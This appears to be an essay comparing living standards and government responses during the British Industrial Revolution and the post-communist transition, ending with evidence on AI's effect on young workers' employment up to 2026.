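Some of the time children spent working would otherwise have been spent at school. Humphries's *Childhood and Child Labour in the British Industrial Revolution* begins with Will Thorne, who was born in 1857, worked as a child and could not read or write until adulthood. Thorne described his life as the story, with variations, of hundreds of thousands of his neighbours in London's East End. Average wages had been rising for decades by the time he was a child in the 1860s.

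Work could also harm children's health directly. According to a column on the economics website VoxEU, adults used violence to drive children at work, and some autobiographers believed that protective laws had saved them from physical collapse. Children whom the laws sent home were glad of the rest, but those from poor families were upset that they could no longer contribute.

Autobiographies have their own selection problem. The writers in the book were all men, so girls appear only as men remembered them. Boys who died of their work or never learned to write left no account, so the memoirs probably understate the worst harms. Some writers may instead have exaggerated. Thorne, for example, wrote his autobiography partly to explain why he had become a socialist.

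### How the verdict depends on the weights

Whether higher pay made up for shorter lives and longer hours depends on how much each of them counts. Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong built their index of English welfare with a method from Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, which converts differences in health, leisure and inequality into equivalent differences in income. In its simplest form, a person's expected welfare is

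*W* = *e* × (*u* + log *c* + *v*(*l*) − ½σ²)

where *e* is life expectancy, *c* is average consumption, *v*(*l*) is the value of leisure time *l*, and σ² measures inequality. Inequality reduces welfare in the same way that risk does. The constant *u* represents the value of being alive for a year, apart from what one consumes. A higher *u* gives more weight to long lives. If everything in the brackets adds up to 1, living 10% longer is worth about as much as having 10% more income. If it adds up to 2, living 10% longer is worth about twice that.

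By this measure, welfare was only 22% higher in 1850 than in 1760. AIER, an American free-market research institute, reports that the index rose by 39% between 1800 and 1850, faster than output per head, which rose by 32%. The two welfare figures imply that welfare fell by about 12% between 1760 and 1800. The rapid progress after 1800 supports an optimistic view, although much of it only reversed this earlier fall.

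The loss before 1800 depends heavily on the weights. Longer lives roughly offset lower wages, so the net loss came mostly from longer hours and greater inequality. Doubling the weight on life expectancy would remove most or all of it, and leaving out hours and inequality would have a similar effect. Older measures such as the United Nations' Human Development Index show clear improvement in these decades because they leave out both.

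The AIER commentary questions whether inequality belongs in the index. The index already uses workers' wages instead of average income, so deducting for inequality as well may count the same disadvantage twice. This objection has some merit, but it does not apply to the longer hours.

The results also depend on the period and the data. *A composite perspective on British living standards during the Industrial Revolution* (Gallardo-Albarrán, 2016), an earlier study that begins in 1781, found that welfare improved first through better health, until the 1810s, and then mainly through higher wages. An Economic History Society summary of related work covering 1780 to 1850 adds that declining health in the 1840s halted the improvement. Some of that decline came from events outside the British economy. Refugees from the Irish famine, many desperately ill, reached Liverpool in 1846 and 1847, and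 cholera struck in 1849.

Crafts (1997), in *Some dimensions of the 'quality of life' during the British industrial revolution*, had already shown that conclusions about the period could change with the weight given to each measure. He argued that historians had attached too much importance to heights, and that concern for the quality of life did not have to lead to a pessimistic view of the period. But he still found urban mortality the least satisfactory part of the record.

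The choice of measure also affects which generation lost. Crafts's 2020 real consumption wage series, which uses Feinstein's money wages, rises by less than 5% between 1790 and 1830, so people who worked through those decades gained little. Clark's real wages for labourers, which Crafts lists alongside Woods's life expectancies, rise by about a third over the same years, mostly after 1810. In the composite index, the worst period came before 1800, and life improved for people who worked in the following decades. The evidence for that earlier loss is weaker than the evidence for slow progress over the whole period, because the loss depends partly on which wage series is used.

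None of the four components measures schooling, pollution or the effects of the factory system on daily life. Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong suspect that including them would strengthen the conclusion that workers' lives did not change substantially until after 1850, by which time a boy who started work at eight in 1820 would have been 38.

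## What British governments did, and whether it helped

British workers' lives were clearly improving by the second half of the nineteenth century. By then Parliament had reformed poor relief, ended the tariff on grain, restricted children's work in textile mills and begun to press towns to clean up their water. These measures may explain only part of the improvement, because wages had started to rise before several of them took effect, and some reached few of the people who needed help.

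*Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change* (Vickers and Ziebarth, 2019), a United Nations working paper, divides government responses to new technology into active and passive ones. Active responses are deliberate attempts to deal with the change, while passive ones come from policies that already existed for other reasons. The paper's British example of a passive response is poor relief. Parliament had made it compulsory by 1601, after disastrous harvests, and two centuries later it was supporting people who had lost work to machines.

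### Poor relief

Each parish taxed local property to support residents who could not support themselves. According to the economic historian George Boyer, the cost rose from 1.0% of national output around 1750 to a peak of 2.7% in 1818–20, far more than other European countries spent. Between 15% and 23% of people in the grain-growing southern counties received relief in 1802–03, compared with less than 10% in the north. The money therefore went mainly to the regions where incomes were falling. Southern farm labourers' real wages had fallen by about 19% between the late 1760s and 1795, and their wives and children were losing spinning and other work at home.

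In May 1795, when war and bad harvests had made bread expensive, magistrates meeting at Speenhamland in Berkshire guaranteed every household a minimum weekly income based on the price of bread and the size of the family. Many southern parishes used similar scales, usually only while food prices were high. Suppose the scale guarantees a family 12 shillings and the father earns 9. The parish pays the other 3. If his employer then cuts his wage to 7 shillings, the parish pays 5, so the family is no worse off and taxpayers cover the 2 shillings the employer saves.

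A royal commission made this criticism in 1834. Boyer thinks farmers did exploit the system, but mostly in a different way. They laid off labourers in winter, left the parish to support them, and hired them back for the harvest. Shopkeepers and small family farmers, who hired nobody, paid part of the cost. They could not easily stop this because people who occupied more property had more votes in parish meetings. Part of the spending therefore subsidized large farmers, though it still kept labourers fed through the winter.

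Poor relief was also meant to keep the peace. The Speenhamland magistrates wanted to prevent food riots as well as hunger, according to the online journal Books and Ideas. Greif and Iyigun (2012), in *Social Institutions, Violence, and Innovations*, tested whether relief did so by comparing 39 English counties between 1650 and 1830. In a later version of the study, they report that relief reduced food riots through most of the eighteenth century, but that the effect faded in the early nineteenth, when relief began to increase population growth instead. The calming effect disappeared just as machines were displacing the most workers. However, parishes may have paid more where they expected trouble, which would make relief look less effective than it was.

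The Swing riots of 1830 helped turn Parliament against the old system. The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 grouped parishes into larger unions and tried to stop them from helping able-bodied people in their own homes. Those who wanted help would have to enter a workhouse, which was deliberately unpleasant. Boyer reports that real spending per head on poor relief fell by 43% between 1831 and 1841. Historians disagree about how strictly local officials applied the new rules. In a sample of London parishes and provincial towns around 1850, most of the working-age men who received help still got it at home.

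The reform came at a bad time for rural women, many of whom were short of work because machines had taken over spinning. If farmers had been pocketing the wage subsidy, they should have had to raise wages once it ended. By itself, a fall in spending shows that poor families received less, but not that wages rose.

### Cheaper bread

Parliament tightened the Corn Laws in 1815 to keep out foreign grain and repealed them in 1846. Working families spent about 65% of their budgets on food around 1830, and nearly half of that on bread and flour, so one might expect repeal to have raised their living standards considerably.

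Irwin and Chepeliev (2020), in *The Economic Consequences of Sir Robert Peel*, estimate that repealing the Corn Laws raised real wages by about 1%. They built a model of the British economy from a table of what each industry bought and sold in 1841, then removed a 28% tariff on grain, roughly the average level before repeal. In the model, Britain was such a large customer that its extra demand raised foreign suppliers' prices by 6% to 9%. Imports were also only 10% to 15% of British grain consumption. The average price of grain in Britain therefore fell by 4% to 5%, and the price of food by about 1%.

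By one estimate, which counts changes in both incomes and prices, repeal of the Corn Laws made the poorer 90% of the population 0.3% to 0.6% better off and the richest 10%, who owned most of the land, 1.4% worse off. On this estimate, repeal explains very little of the rise in real wages during the 1840s.

Other models give larger effects. In Jeffrey Williamson's, unskilled wages rise by 12%, but Irwin and Chepeliev argue that its simplified structure exaggerates the effects of policy. Kevin O'Rourke's gives 3% to 6%, but it simulates a large fall in the price of grain rather than the removal of a tariff. The 1% estimate measures only what workers gained from ending the Corn Laws as they stood in the 1840s. The laws probably cost workers more in the mid-1830s, when the tariff had reached 40% or more and almost no foreign wheat came in. Free trade also became more valuable as foreign farming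 expanded. Imports supplied about 40% of Britain's wheat after 1849.

### Children in the mills

Parliament passed its first Factory Act in 1802 but did not create full-time inspectors until the Act of 1833. That Act banned textile mills from employing children under nine. According to Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, children aged nine to thirteen could work eight hours a day, plus two hours of schooling, and teenagers could work twelve. Silk mills, which relied most on children, were exempt from most of the rules. An Act of 1844 lowered the minimum age to eight, but cut younger children's hours to six and a half a day and required three hours of school.

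The law appears to have worked quickly. Inspectors counted 56,000 children under 13 in textile factories in 1835 and 33,000 in 1838, and children's share of the workforce halved to 8%. Nardinelli (1980) notes in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* that inspectors began to enforce the Act only after the 1835 count, but argues that child labour was already declining for economic reasons. One was the shift to steam power, since children's share of the workforce in 1835 was at least 50% higher in water-powered mills than in steam-powered ones.

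You and Tertzakian (2025), in *Child labour and industrialization*, doubt that there was such a fall. They looked up children from two cotton firms' registers in the 1851 census and found that it had missed the jobs of about a third of them. Correcting only the cotton figures for this error gives a total of 58,000 children under 13 working in textiles in 1851, slightly more than the inspectors had counted in 1835. But the two totals are not strictly comparable, because the census included children who did textile work at home and the inspectors counted only those in factories.

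The firms' own records are better evidence. At the Strutt family's mills in Derbyshire, children under 13 made up 18% of the workforce in 1838, 22% in 1841 and 11.5% in 1844. Their numbers then held steady until 1860 before falling. New machines did not replace children in every job. By 1851 Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire employed none in the rooms with its most mature spinning technology, but it had 36 in other jobs, such as winding and carding. Both firms were unusually large and could afford to run schools and organize shifts of part-time children. Smaller mills may have stopped hiring children because of the law, which would explain at least part of the fall that the inspectors reported.

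Head counts also don't capture what may have been the main benefit, shorter hours and some schooling for the children who kept their mill jobs. From 1844 the law limited these children to six and a half hours a day. Their families lost earnings as a result. At Quarry Bank, part-time children earned 1s 3d a week, half the starting wage for full-time work.

The Acts reached only a minority of working children. In the uncorrected 1851 census, about 17% of employed children aged 8 to 12 worked in textiles and 29% in farming and other primary industries. An 1842 law protected children in mines, though much less strictly, and Parliament did not extend factory rules to most other workshops until the 1860s.

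### Water and sewers

Parliament passed a Public Health Act in 1848, but the Acts that required towns to provide clean water and sewage disposal, and offered them cheap loans, came in 1866, 1872 and 1875. Death rates fell as towns built these systems. In the 1860s, for instance, life expectancy in Hull was about the same as in Sunderland. By the 1890s it was three years higher, and Hull had invested about twice as much per head.

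Comparing towns at a single date would be misleading, because unhealthy towns had more reason to build. In the data that Chapman (2018) used for *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain’s urban mortality decline 1861-1900*, towns that invested more actually had higher death rates. Researchers therefore compare changes within each town, using an equation of this form:

*M*ᵢₜ = β*K*ᵢₜ + γ*X*ᵢₜ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ₜ + *e*ᵢₜ

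*M* is the death rate in town *i* in period *t*, *K* is the town's sanitary investment per head, and *X* covers characteristics such as the age of its population and the value of its property. *a* accounts for anything permanent about a town, such as its location, and *b* for anything that affects all towns at once, such as a hot summer. *e* is whatever remains unexplained. If investment saves lives, β is negative.

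Chapman measured investment by the outstanding debts of about 900 town authorities, although these debts also paid for gasworks and, later, trams. He estimated that investment explained about 30% of the decline in urban death rates between 1861 and 1900. This estimate could be too low if towns built sewers because they expected health to get worse. He therefore used each town's investment in the previous decade to predict its current investment, and based a second estimate, of between 45% and 60%, on the predicted part. This method assumes that earlier investment affected later deaths only through later investment, which Chapman concedes is open to doubt. In support of these estimates, investment had no clear relationship with deaths in childbirth or from violence, which sewers should not affect.

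*New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline* (Aidt, Davenport and Gray, 2022) used actual spending on water and sewers, and death records that matched the towns' boundaries. Such records exist for only the 16 largest towns outside London, and only 11 of those had public water supplies. Sewers accounted for about 13% of the fall in death rates between 1880 and 1909, and had larger effects where a town had also invested heavily in water. Spending on water alone had no clear effect.

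When Aidt and colleagues repeated Chapman's analysis on their 16 towns, they found a significant effect of debt only if they included the 1860s, for which the debt figures begin in 1867. This may be because the figures for that decade are poor, or because the first clean water supplies saved the most lives. Water investment accounts for about 39% of the fall in infant mortality in Liverpool, Manchester, Salford and Leeds between 1845 and 1884, which supports the second explanation, but four towns are too few to settle the matter.

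Oddly, sewers reduced deaths overall but had no measurable effect on deaths from diarrhoea or typhoid, the diseases they should have prevented most directly. Some historians also point out that death rates fell in the countryside, where there was little investment in sanitation. Sanitation probably accounts for between an eighth and a third of the decline in urban death rates in the late nineteenth century. Even an eighth would make it one of the more effective things British governments did for townspeople.

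### Schools, unions and the vote

Other reforms gave workers more education and more power, mostly after 1860. An Act of 1870 created local boards to build schools where there were too few, and attendance became compulsory in 1880. Nardinelli finds that children's employment in textile factories had been rising again since 1860 and that compulsory schooling ended the rise, although the Strutt mills were already employing fewer children. Parliament lifted its ban on unions in 1824 and gave them secure legal status in 1871. The Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote mainly to middle-class men. Many urban working men got the vote in 1867 and many rural ones in 1884, but all men and most women over 30 did not have it until 1918.

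Acemoglu and Johnson argue that growth became widely shared because power shifted towards workers. Allen argues that wages recovered once investment had caught up with the new technology, and that this required no shift in power. The timing supports Allen's account of how the recovery began, because real wages were already rising in the 1830s and 1840s, when few workers could vote and employers could have them jailed for leaving a job before their contract ended.

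Timing no longer distinguishes the two explanations after 1860, because wages grew faster than output per worker in Allen's figures in the same decades that workers were gaining political and legal rights. The Master and Servant laws, which made it a crime for workers to break an employment contract, provide more direct evidence. Vickers and Ziebarth describe research by Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman, who found that prosecutions increased when the textile, iron and coal industries were booming, which is when workers could most easily have found better pay elsewhere. After Parliament abolished the penalties in 1875, wages rose in the counties that had prosecuted the most workers.

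The law had therefore been holding down some workers' pay. This supports Acemoglu and Johnson's general point, though it does not show how much of the national rise in wages came from the change in the law. Most plausibly, investment and faster productivity growth started the recovery, and workers' new rights later helped them gain more from it.

### How long the remedies took

Poor relief was the only help available from the start, because it did not require a new law. The other measures came decades after the problems they addressed:

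| Harm | Remedy | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Child labour in cotton mills, from the 1780s | Inspectors enforce limits on hours, after 1835 | About 50 years |
| Lack of schooling among working children, from the 1780s | Compulsory attendance, 1880 | About 100 years |
| Ban on unions, 1799 | Ban lifted, 1824; secure legal status, 1871 | 25 to 72 years |
| Tighter limits on grain imports, 1815 | Repeal, 1846 | 31 years |
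| High death rates in large towns, on record from 1838 | Duty to provide clean water and sewers, 1866–75 | 28 to 37 years |

The starting dates for child labour and schooling are approximate, since children had always worked. Hand spinners are not in the table because Parliament never passed a measure to help them.

The unpredictability of new technology, which Vickers and Ziebarth argue forces governments to improvise, explains little of Britain's delay in acting on food prices and unions. The Corn Law of 1815 provoked an immediate outcry, as Irwin and Chepeliev note, and Parliament could have repealed it at any time. But landowners dominated Parliament and profited from expensive grain. As late as 1844, Conservative members voted 308 to 1 against a motion for repeal, according to *Critical Juncture Theory and the Repeal of the British Corn Laws*.

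The delay in regulating factories was also mostly political, though enforcement was difficult in practice. England did not register births nationally until 1837, so the first inspectors often could not reliably check a child's age. Schooling could not be made compulsory until there were enough schools, but Parliament did little before 1870 to ensure that every district had one.

Sanitation faced the most serious technical obstacles. Towns had to bring water from distant hills, and many at first discharged untreated sewage into rivers that other people used. Clear guidelines for treating sewage appeared only after 1898. Money was also an obstacle. According to Aidt and colleagues, Chapman's *Interest Rates, Sanitation Infrastructure, and Mortality Decline in Nineteenth-Century England and Wales* found that towns built more when loans became cheaper after 1887. But much of the delay was political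 here too, because councils could keep local taxes down by building very little.

British governments put no effective remedy for coal smoke in place during the nineteenth century. Vickers and Ziebarth cite an estimate that coal use explains a third of the gap in death rates between town and country. In 1871 an official report described simple, cheap ways to burn less coal, but the government failed to act on them.

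## Eastern Europe and Russia after communism

British governments had decades to respond to industrialization. After 1989, governments in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union replaced their economic systems in a few years, while their economies were shrinking. They freed prices, opened up to trade and sold or gave away thousands of state firms.

The post-communist upheaval is useful mainly as evidence about the speed of change. New machines did not cause it, so we can learn little from it about how technology changes the demand for labour. Output also collapsed, whereas AI would presumably raise output and leave governments with more to share out.

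### Three recessions

The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development scores countries on their progress with market reforms. By its scores, twelve countries had freed most prices by 1991, another twelve did so in 1992 or 1993, and five waited until 1994 or 1995. Poland, the Czech Republic and Russia moved within two years of one another, but their recessions were very different. The figures for output, jobs and wages are approximate:

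| | Poland | Czech Republic | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most prices freed | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 |
| Fall in output since 1989 | A sixth, by 1991 | An eighth, by 1992 | Over 40%, by 1998 |
| Output back at its 1989 level | 1996 | Around 2000 | Around 2007 |
| Fall in employment | 15%, by 1993 | 10%, by 1993 | 15%, by 1998 |
| Fall in real wages | A quarter, in 1990 | A quarter, in 1991 | More than half, by 1999 |

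A Pole who was 45 in 1989 was 52 when Poland's output recovered. A Russian of the same age was 63 when Russia's did, and Russian men could draw a pension at 60. Russia's recession was much deeper, but employment fell no further than in Poland because Russian firms tended to keep their workers and pay them less, or pay them months late.

Adserà, Dalla Pozza and colleagues (2019), in *Transition from Plan to Market, Height and Well-Being*, warn that income data for the region are poor because much activity was underground and prices were distorted. The fall in real wages is probably overstated, since wages under communism often could not buy what people wanted. Poland, for example, rationed food in the 1980s. But a recovery in output did not help everyone. Wroński (2023), in *The full distribution of adult height in Poland*, notes that most of Poland's income gains went to the top income groups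 and that mass unemployment lasted into the early 2000s.

### The deaths of working-age Russians

Between 1991 and 1994, life expectancy in Russia fell from 63.4 to 57.4 years for men and from 74.2 to 71.1 for women, according to *Mortality in Russia Since the Fall of the Soviet Union* (Brainerd 2021). Each figure is how long people would live on average if that year's death rates lasted all their lives, though nobody lived a whole life at those rates. But deaths did rise, and researchers who have checked the death records do not think that a change in their quality explains the rise.

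Economic crises usually kill the very young and the very old. In this one, the death rate between 1989 and 1994 rose by 116% among men aged 40 to 44 and by 85% among women of that age, but by only 15% among men in their early eighties. It fell slightly among boys aged five to nine. Heart disease, strokes, accidents, violence and suicide caused most of the extra deaths. Less-educated people had much higher death rates than those with higher education.

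Not every country that had a recession had a mortality crisis. *Between 'Pioneers' of the Cardiovascular Revolution and Its 'Late Followers'* finds that death rates fell fairly steadily in Poland and the Czech Republic during the 1990s. A sharp fall in output and wages was therefore not enough to cause a crisis like Russia's. Brainerd reports that studies comparing countries and regions have also helped to rule out worse medical care, pollution and poor nutrition as causes. The remaining possible causes are privatization, alcohol and stress.

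### Did privatization kill?

Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 across post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They counted a country as a mass privatizer if it transferred at least a quarter of its large state firms to private owners within two years, through vouchers and giveaways to insiders. Mass privatization was associated with a 12.8% rise in men's death rates, after adjusting for price reform, trade reform and changes in income. It was also associated with much higher male unemployment, which they proposed as a link between privatization and the deaths. The association with death rates disappeared in countries where more than 45% of people belonged to a social organization.

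Earle and Gehlbach (2010), in *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, found this result fragile. In their letter to *The Lancet*, *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010), they recoded mass privatization to match the published definition, allowed a year or two for it to affect deaths, and adjusted for each country's long-term mortality trend. Any one of these changes greatly weakened the association, and any two eliminated it. Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski (2010), in *Did mass privatisation really increase post-communist male mortality?*, also rejected the original claim after reanalysing the same data.

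Stuckler, King and McKee (2010) replied that their critics had made biologically implausible assumptions and taken money from organizations that supported privatization. They have a point about timing, since a suicide or a fatal drinking bout can follow a shock within weeks. The coding problem is harder to dismiss. Stuckler told RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, that journalists were wrong to report privatization as a direct cause of the deaths.

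The part of the argument about job loss turned out to be weak. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, Earle described data on nearly every manufacturing firm that Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine inherited from communism. Firms that passed to domestic owners did not cut noticeably more jobs than similar firms that stayed state-owned, and firms that passed to foreign owners usually expanded. In Russia, privatization to domestic owners appears to have lowered productivity more than output, so these firms employed slightly more people than they otherwise would have.

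But Russian workers could lose a great deal without losing their jobs. Large Soviet employers had provided housing, health care, child care and holidays, and local governments often could not afford to replace these services. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) studied towns dominated by one firm, whose fate affected almost everyone. The researchers chose ten towns whose main firm had transferred at least 90% of its shares within two years, and matched them with ten similar towns where the figure was below 50%. Interviewers asked residents what had happened to their parents, siblings and partners.

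The sample included 12,086 men, of whom 1,190 died between 1992 and 1998. Men's death rates were 13% higher in the towns that privatized quickly (margin of error 1% to 26%). The gap did not appear between 1985 and 1991, before privatization, or among relatives who had spent much of the 1990s living elsewhere. These two checks make this the best evidence against fast privatization, though it comes from only twenty towns and relies on people's memories of events two decades earlier.

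Even if the estimate is right, the speed of privatization explains only a small part of the crisis. According to *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region*, premature deaths among Russian men rose from 1,113 per 100,000 in 1990 to 1,875 in 1994, an increase of 68%. A 13% gap could account for most of that increase only if death rates in the slowly privatized towns had risen very little.

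### Vodka and stress

Researchers on every side of this dispute agree that many of the dead had been drinking heavily. Brainerd describes a study of 48,000 deaths in three Siberian cities, which concluded that alcohol may have caused more than half of all deaths among Russian men between 1990 and 2001. Researchers disagree about why people drank so much more in the early 1990s.

One explanation for the rise in deaths begins with Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol from 1985 to 1988, which cut production, raised prices and saved many lives. In 2013 the economists Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller argued that much of the later crisis consisted of deaths the campaign had postponed. Suppose ten heavy drinkers die each year in a town. A campaign saves four of them a year for three years, then ends, and all twelve survivors die over the next three years, in addition to the usual ten a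 year. Deaths rise from six a year to fourteen without any new cause. Regions where people drank more before the campaign saw larger falls in mortality during it and larger rises afterwards.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman instead blamed cheap vodka. Its price fell by 77% relative to other prices between 1990 and 1994, partly because officials feared that letting it rise would be unpopular.

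In *Did Alcohol Policy Really Cause the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis?* (2021), Azarova, Scheiring and colleagues repeated both analyses and found that the results depended on sparsely populated regions in the Far East. Data from the rest of Russia, home to about 80% of the population, supported neither explanation. This test is somewhat unfair because they selected the Far Eastern regions partly by how much each affected the result. But they also found no robust support for either explanation in separate data on 534 towns in European Russia. King co-wrote this paper and both studies that attribute the deaths to privatization.

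Postponed deaths cannot explain the whole crisis. In the invented town, deaths return to ten a year once the survivors have died. Russian men's life expectancy recovered for a few years after 1994, but it fell by two years after the financial crisis of 1998 and was still only about 59 in 2005, seventeen years after the campaign ended. Hungary had no such campaign, yet death rates among people aged 35 to 39 were 45% higher there in 1994 than in 1988.

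Stress fits the timing better, including the second fall after 1998, but it is hard to measure and to separate from alcohol. *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* points out that the state gave up control of alcohol sales just as people faced job losses, hyperinflation and unpaid wages. Someone who drank himself to death in 1993 may have done so out of desperation, because vodka was cheap, or both. Brainerd, who reviewed the research almost thirty years after the crisis, concludes that its underlying causes remain only partly understood.

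### Children born at the start

The transition also harmed people too young to work or drink. Their adult height reflects hardship in early childhood, as it did for the first farmers. Adserà and colleagues used a 2016 survey that asked people in 29 post-communist countries and five others how tall they were. They compared people who were infants when their country freed most prices with people born earlier or later in the same country, allowing for each country's long-term trend in height. Because countries freed prices in different years, this method can separate the effect of reform from that of shared events such as the fall of the Berlin Wall.

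People born in the year of reform were 1.2 cm shorter than the trend predicted, and those born in that year or the year before were 1.0 cm shorter on average. The published version, *Height and well-being during the transition from plan to market* (2021), also reports a loss of about 1 cm. That is roughly a third of the loss estimated for Europe's first farmers, but it appeared within a few birth years. The loss was about the same for men and women, and for children of more and less educated parents.

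Falling incomes explain only part of the loss of height. By the 2019 estimates, a 40% fall in output per person would reduce height by 0.3 to 0.4 cm. Adjusting for infant mortality shrinks the effect of transition, which suggests that failing health services contributed. Russian data suggest that a shortage of meat did too.

The results do not prove that the reforms themselves caused the damage. Average height had begun to fall a few years before governments freed prices, when several planned economies were already short of food. There was no measurable effect on children who were in the womb in the year of reform, though most of them spent their infancy in the same hard times. Adserà and colleagues attribute this to imprecise birth dates. They could also compare siblings in Russia, where children born around the start of the transition were clearly shorter for their age than their brothers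 and sisters, but the gap became smaller and mostly insignificant after adjusting for the general rise in height.

The loss was concentrated in the poorer countries, particularly in Central Asia, the Caucasus, Russia and its western neighbours. But Poland was affected too. Wroński used heights recorded on 36 million Polish identity cards and found that men born in 1996 were no taller than those born in 1990, after decades of rapid increases. People were 0.4 to 0.9 cm shorter in municipalities where unemployment was higher after the transition. Growth in height had already slowed in the 1980s, so the transition was probably not the only reason it stopped.

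In 2016 these shorter cohorts were slightly more satisfied with their lives than people born earlier or later, and no less likely to have a job. They were also 13 to 20 percentage points more likely to have a degree, although many of the younger people in the comparison were still studying. More than two decades after governments freed prices, people who had been entering work at the time, aged 18 to 25, were less satisfied than others, but by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale.

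For years, people in post-communist countries were less satisfied with life than people with similar incomes elsewhere. This gap took a quarter of a century to close. It was still present in 2010–11 and had closed by 2016. The surveys could not include the men who had died in the meantime. Such a gap can also close because people elsewhere become less satisfied.

### Policy or starting conditions?

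Poland freed most prices almost at once but privatized its large firms slowly. It let many older workers leave on early-retirement or disability pensions, and it paid unemployment benefits widely at first, then tightened the rules. The Czech government subsidized new jobs and kept unemployment low while quickly privatizing much of its industry through vouchers. Russia also used vouchers, but its unemployment benefits were so small that many people without work did not claim them, and remaining formally employed at a factory, even unpaid, was often the better option.

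Polish and Czech policies may not fully explain why these countries avoided a mortality crisis, because both also started from a better position. Russia already had the region's highest premature death rate among men in the early 1980s. Rapid privatization did not always lead to more deaths, as the Czech case shows. Earle and Gehlbach note that even Stuckler and colleagues found an association between rapid privatization and higher mortality only in the former Soviet Union.

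Latvia's experience suggests that the Soviet legacy contributed heavily to the rise in deaths. Premature deaths among Latvian men rose from 1,090 per 100,000 in 1990 to 1,773 in 1994, nearly as steep an increase as Russia's, though the two countries were by then following different policies. Life expectancy in the Baltic countries later recovered especially fast, so policy may have affected how long the crisis lasted more than whether it happened.

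International comparisons cannot isolate the effect of any one policy, because there are fewer than thirty countries and most of them changed many policies at once. The Russian study of twenty towns is more convincing because comparing towns within a country avoids much of this problem, but the method works only for policies that varied from town to town. Pensions and unemployment pay were national, so their contribution to Poland's easier transition is plausible but unproven. Adserà and colleagues recommend compensating the likely losers from the start of a reform, partly to deny populists a grievance, but concede that those losers are hard to identify in advance.

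## AI and the labour market up to late 2026

Nothing comparable to the post-communist recessions, which hit whole countries within a year or two, has happened in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The trade publication HRD America put US unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, though employers had 6,000 fewer workers than a month earlier. The clearest sign of harm is among people in their early twenties, who are finding it harder to get the office jobs in which AI is most useful. Economists disagree about how much harder it has become and whether AI is the reason.

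### Fewer openings for the young

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, track employment with records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million American workers. They follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sort occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, meaning how susceptible their tasks are to automation by a language model. Bookkeeping, unlike construction, is highly exposed.

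Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 grew by about 10% in the three least exposed groups and fell by about 11% in the two most exposed. For every 100 people of that age who had jobs at the start, the figures work out as follows:

| | November 2022 | June 2026 | If both had grown by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less exposed jobs | 43 | 47 | 47 |
| More exposed jobs | 57 | 51 | 63 |
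| Total | 100 | 98 | 110 |

The study's main result is a shortfall of 19%, the gap between 51 and 63. The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025. Much of the shortfall reflects growth in other work, and total employment in the age group fell by only about 2%, so the result does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs.

Experienced workers show no such gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them into exposed jobs, not because firms dismissed more of them. Fewer workers of all kinds have been leaving their jobs since 2022, and among the young the drop was at least as large in exposed occupations as elsewhere. Craft bootmaking in Victorian England also shrank largely through reduced hiring of the young, but it lost two-thirds of its jobs. Total employment in the most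 exposed fifth of occupations is still growing, by about 4% since 2022 compared with 6% for the whole sample.

Pay has changed much less than hiring. Among young recruits, real starting salaries show no clear relationship with exposure to AI. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs at every age. These figures leave out bonuses and company shares, which make up more of the pay in exposed occupations than elsewhere, so they could miss some losses.

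The strongest evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. The AI company Anthropic publishes data on what people use its model Claude for, and classifies each use as automating a task or assisting the person doing it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations on both measures. Where automation was one standard deviation higher (roughly a typical difference between occupations), employment of people aged 22 to 25 grew by about 10 percentage points less. The effect was close to zero for workers over 40, whose employment grew slightly faster where AI mostly assisted.

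They suggest that AI is good at the textbook knowledge that new graduates have to offer, and less good at what people learn from years of practice. Their measures of the two kinds of knowledge fit this idea, but the link between textbook knowledge and slow hiring is no longer significant once they adjust for how many workers in each occupation have degrees.

### What else could explain the gap

The US central bank began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage hiring. Remote work is another candidate, because it may make juniors harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each of these, using firms with records back to 2018. The table compares employment growth among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed:

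| Adjusted for | Difference in growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates seem to explain almost none of the gap. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from rate changes before 2020 that mainly affected goods-producing industries, so it could understate how much the 2022 increases hurt office work.

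Education is the more serious problem. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and the estimate with all three adjustments is compatible with anything from a 19-point loss to a 3-point gain. If something other than AI, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, has hurt graduates' prospects, the smaller figure is the better guide to AI's effect. But if AI mostly replaces the skills that a degree provides, adjusting for degrees removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. These explanations are hard to separate with the data, because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations. Among occupations with few graduates, young workers' employment still fell in the most exposed ones and rose in the least exposed, so graduates' problems can't be the whole explanation.

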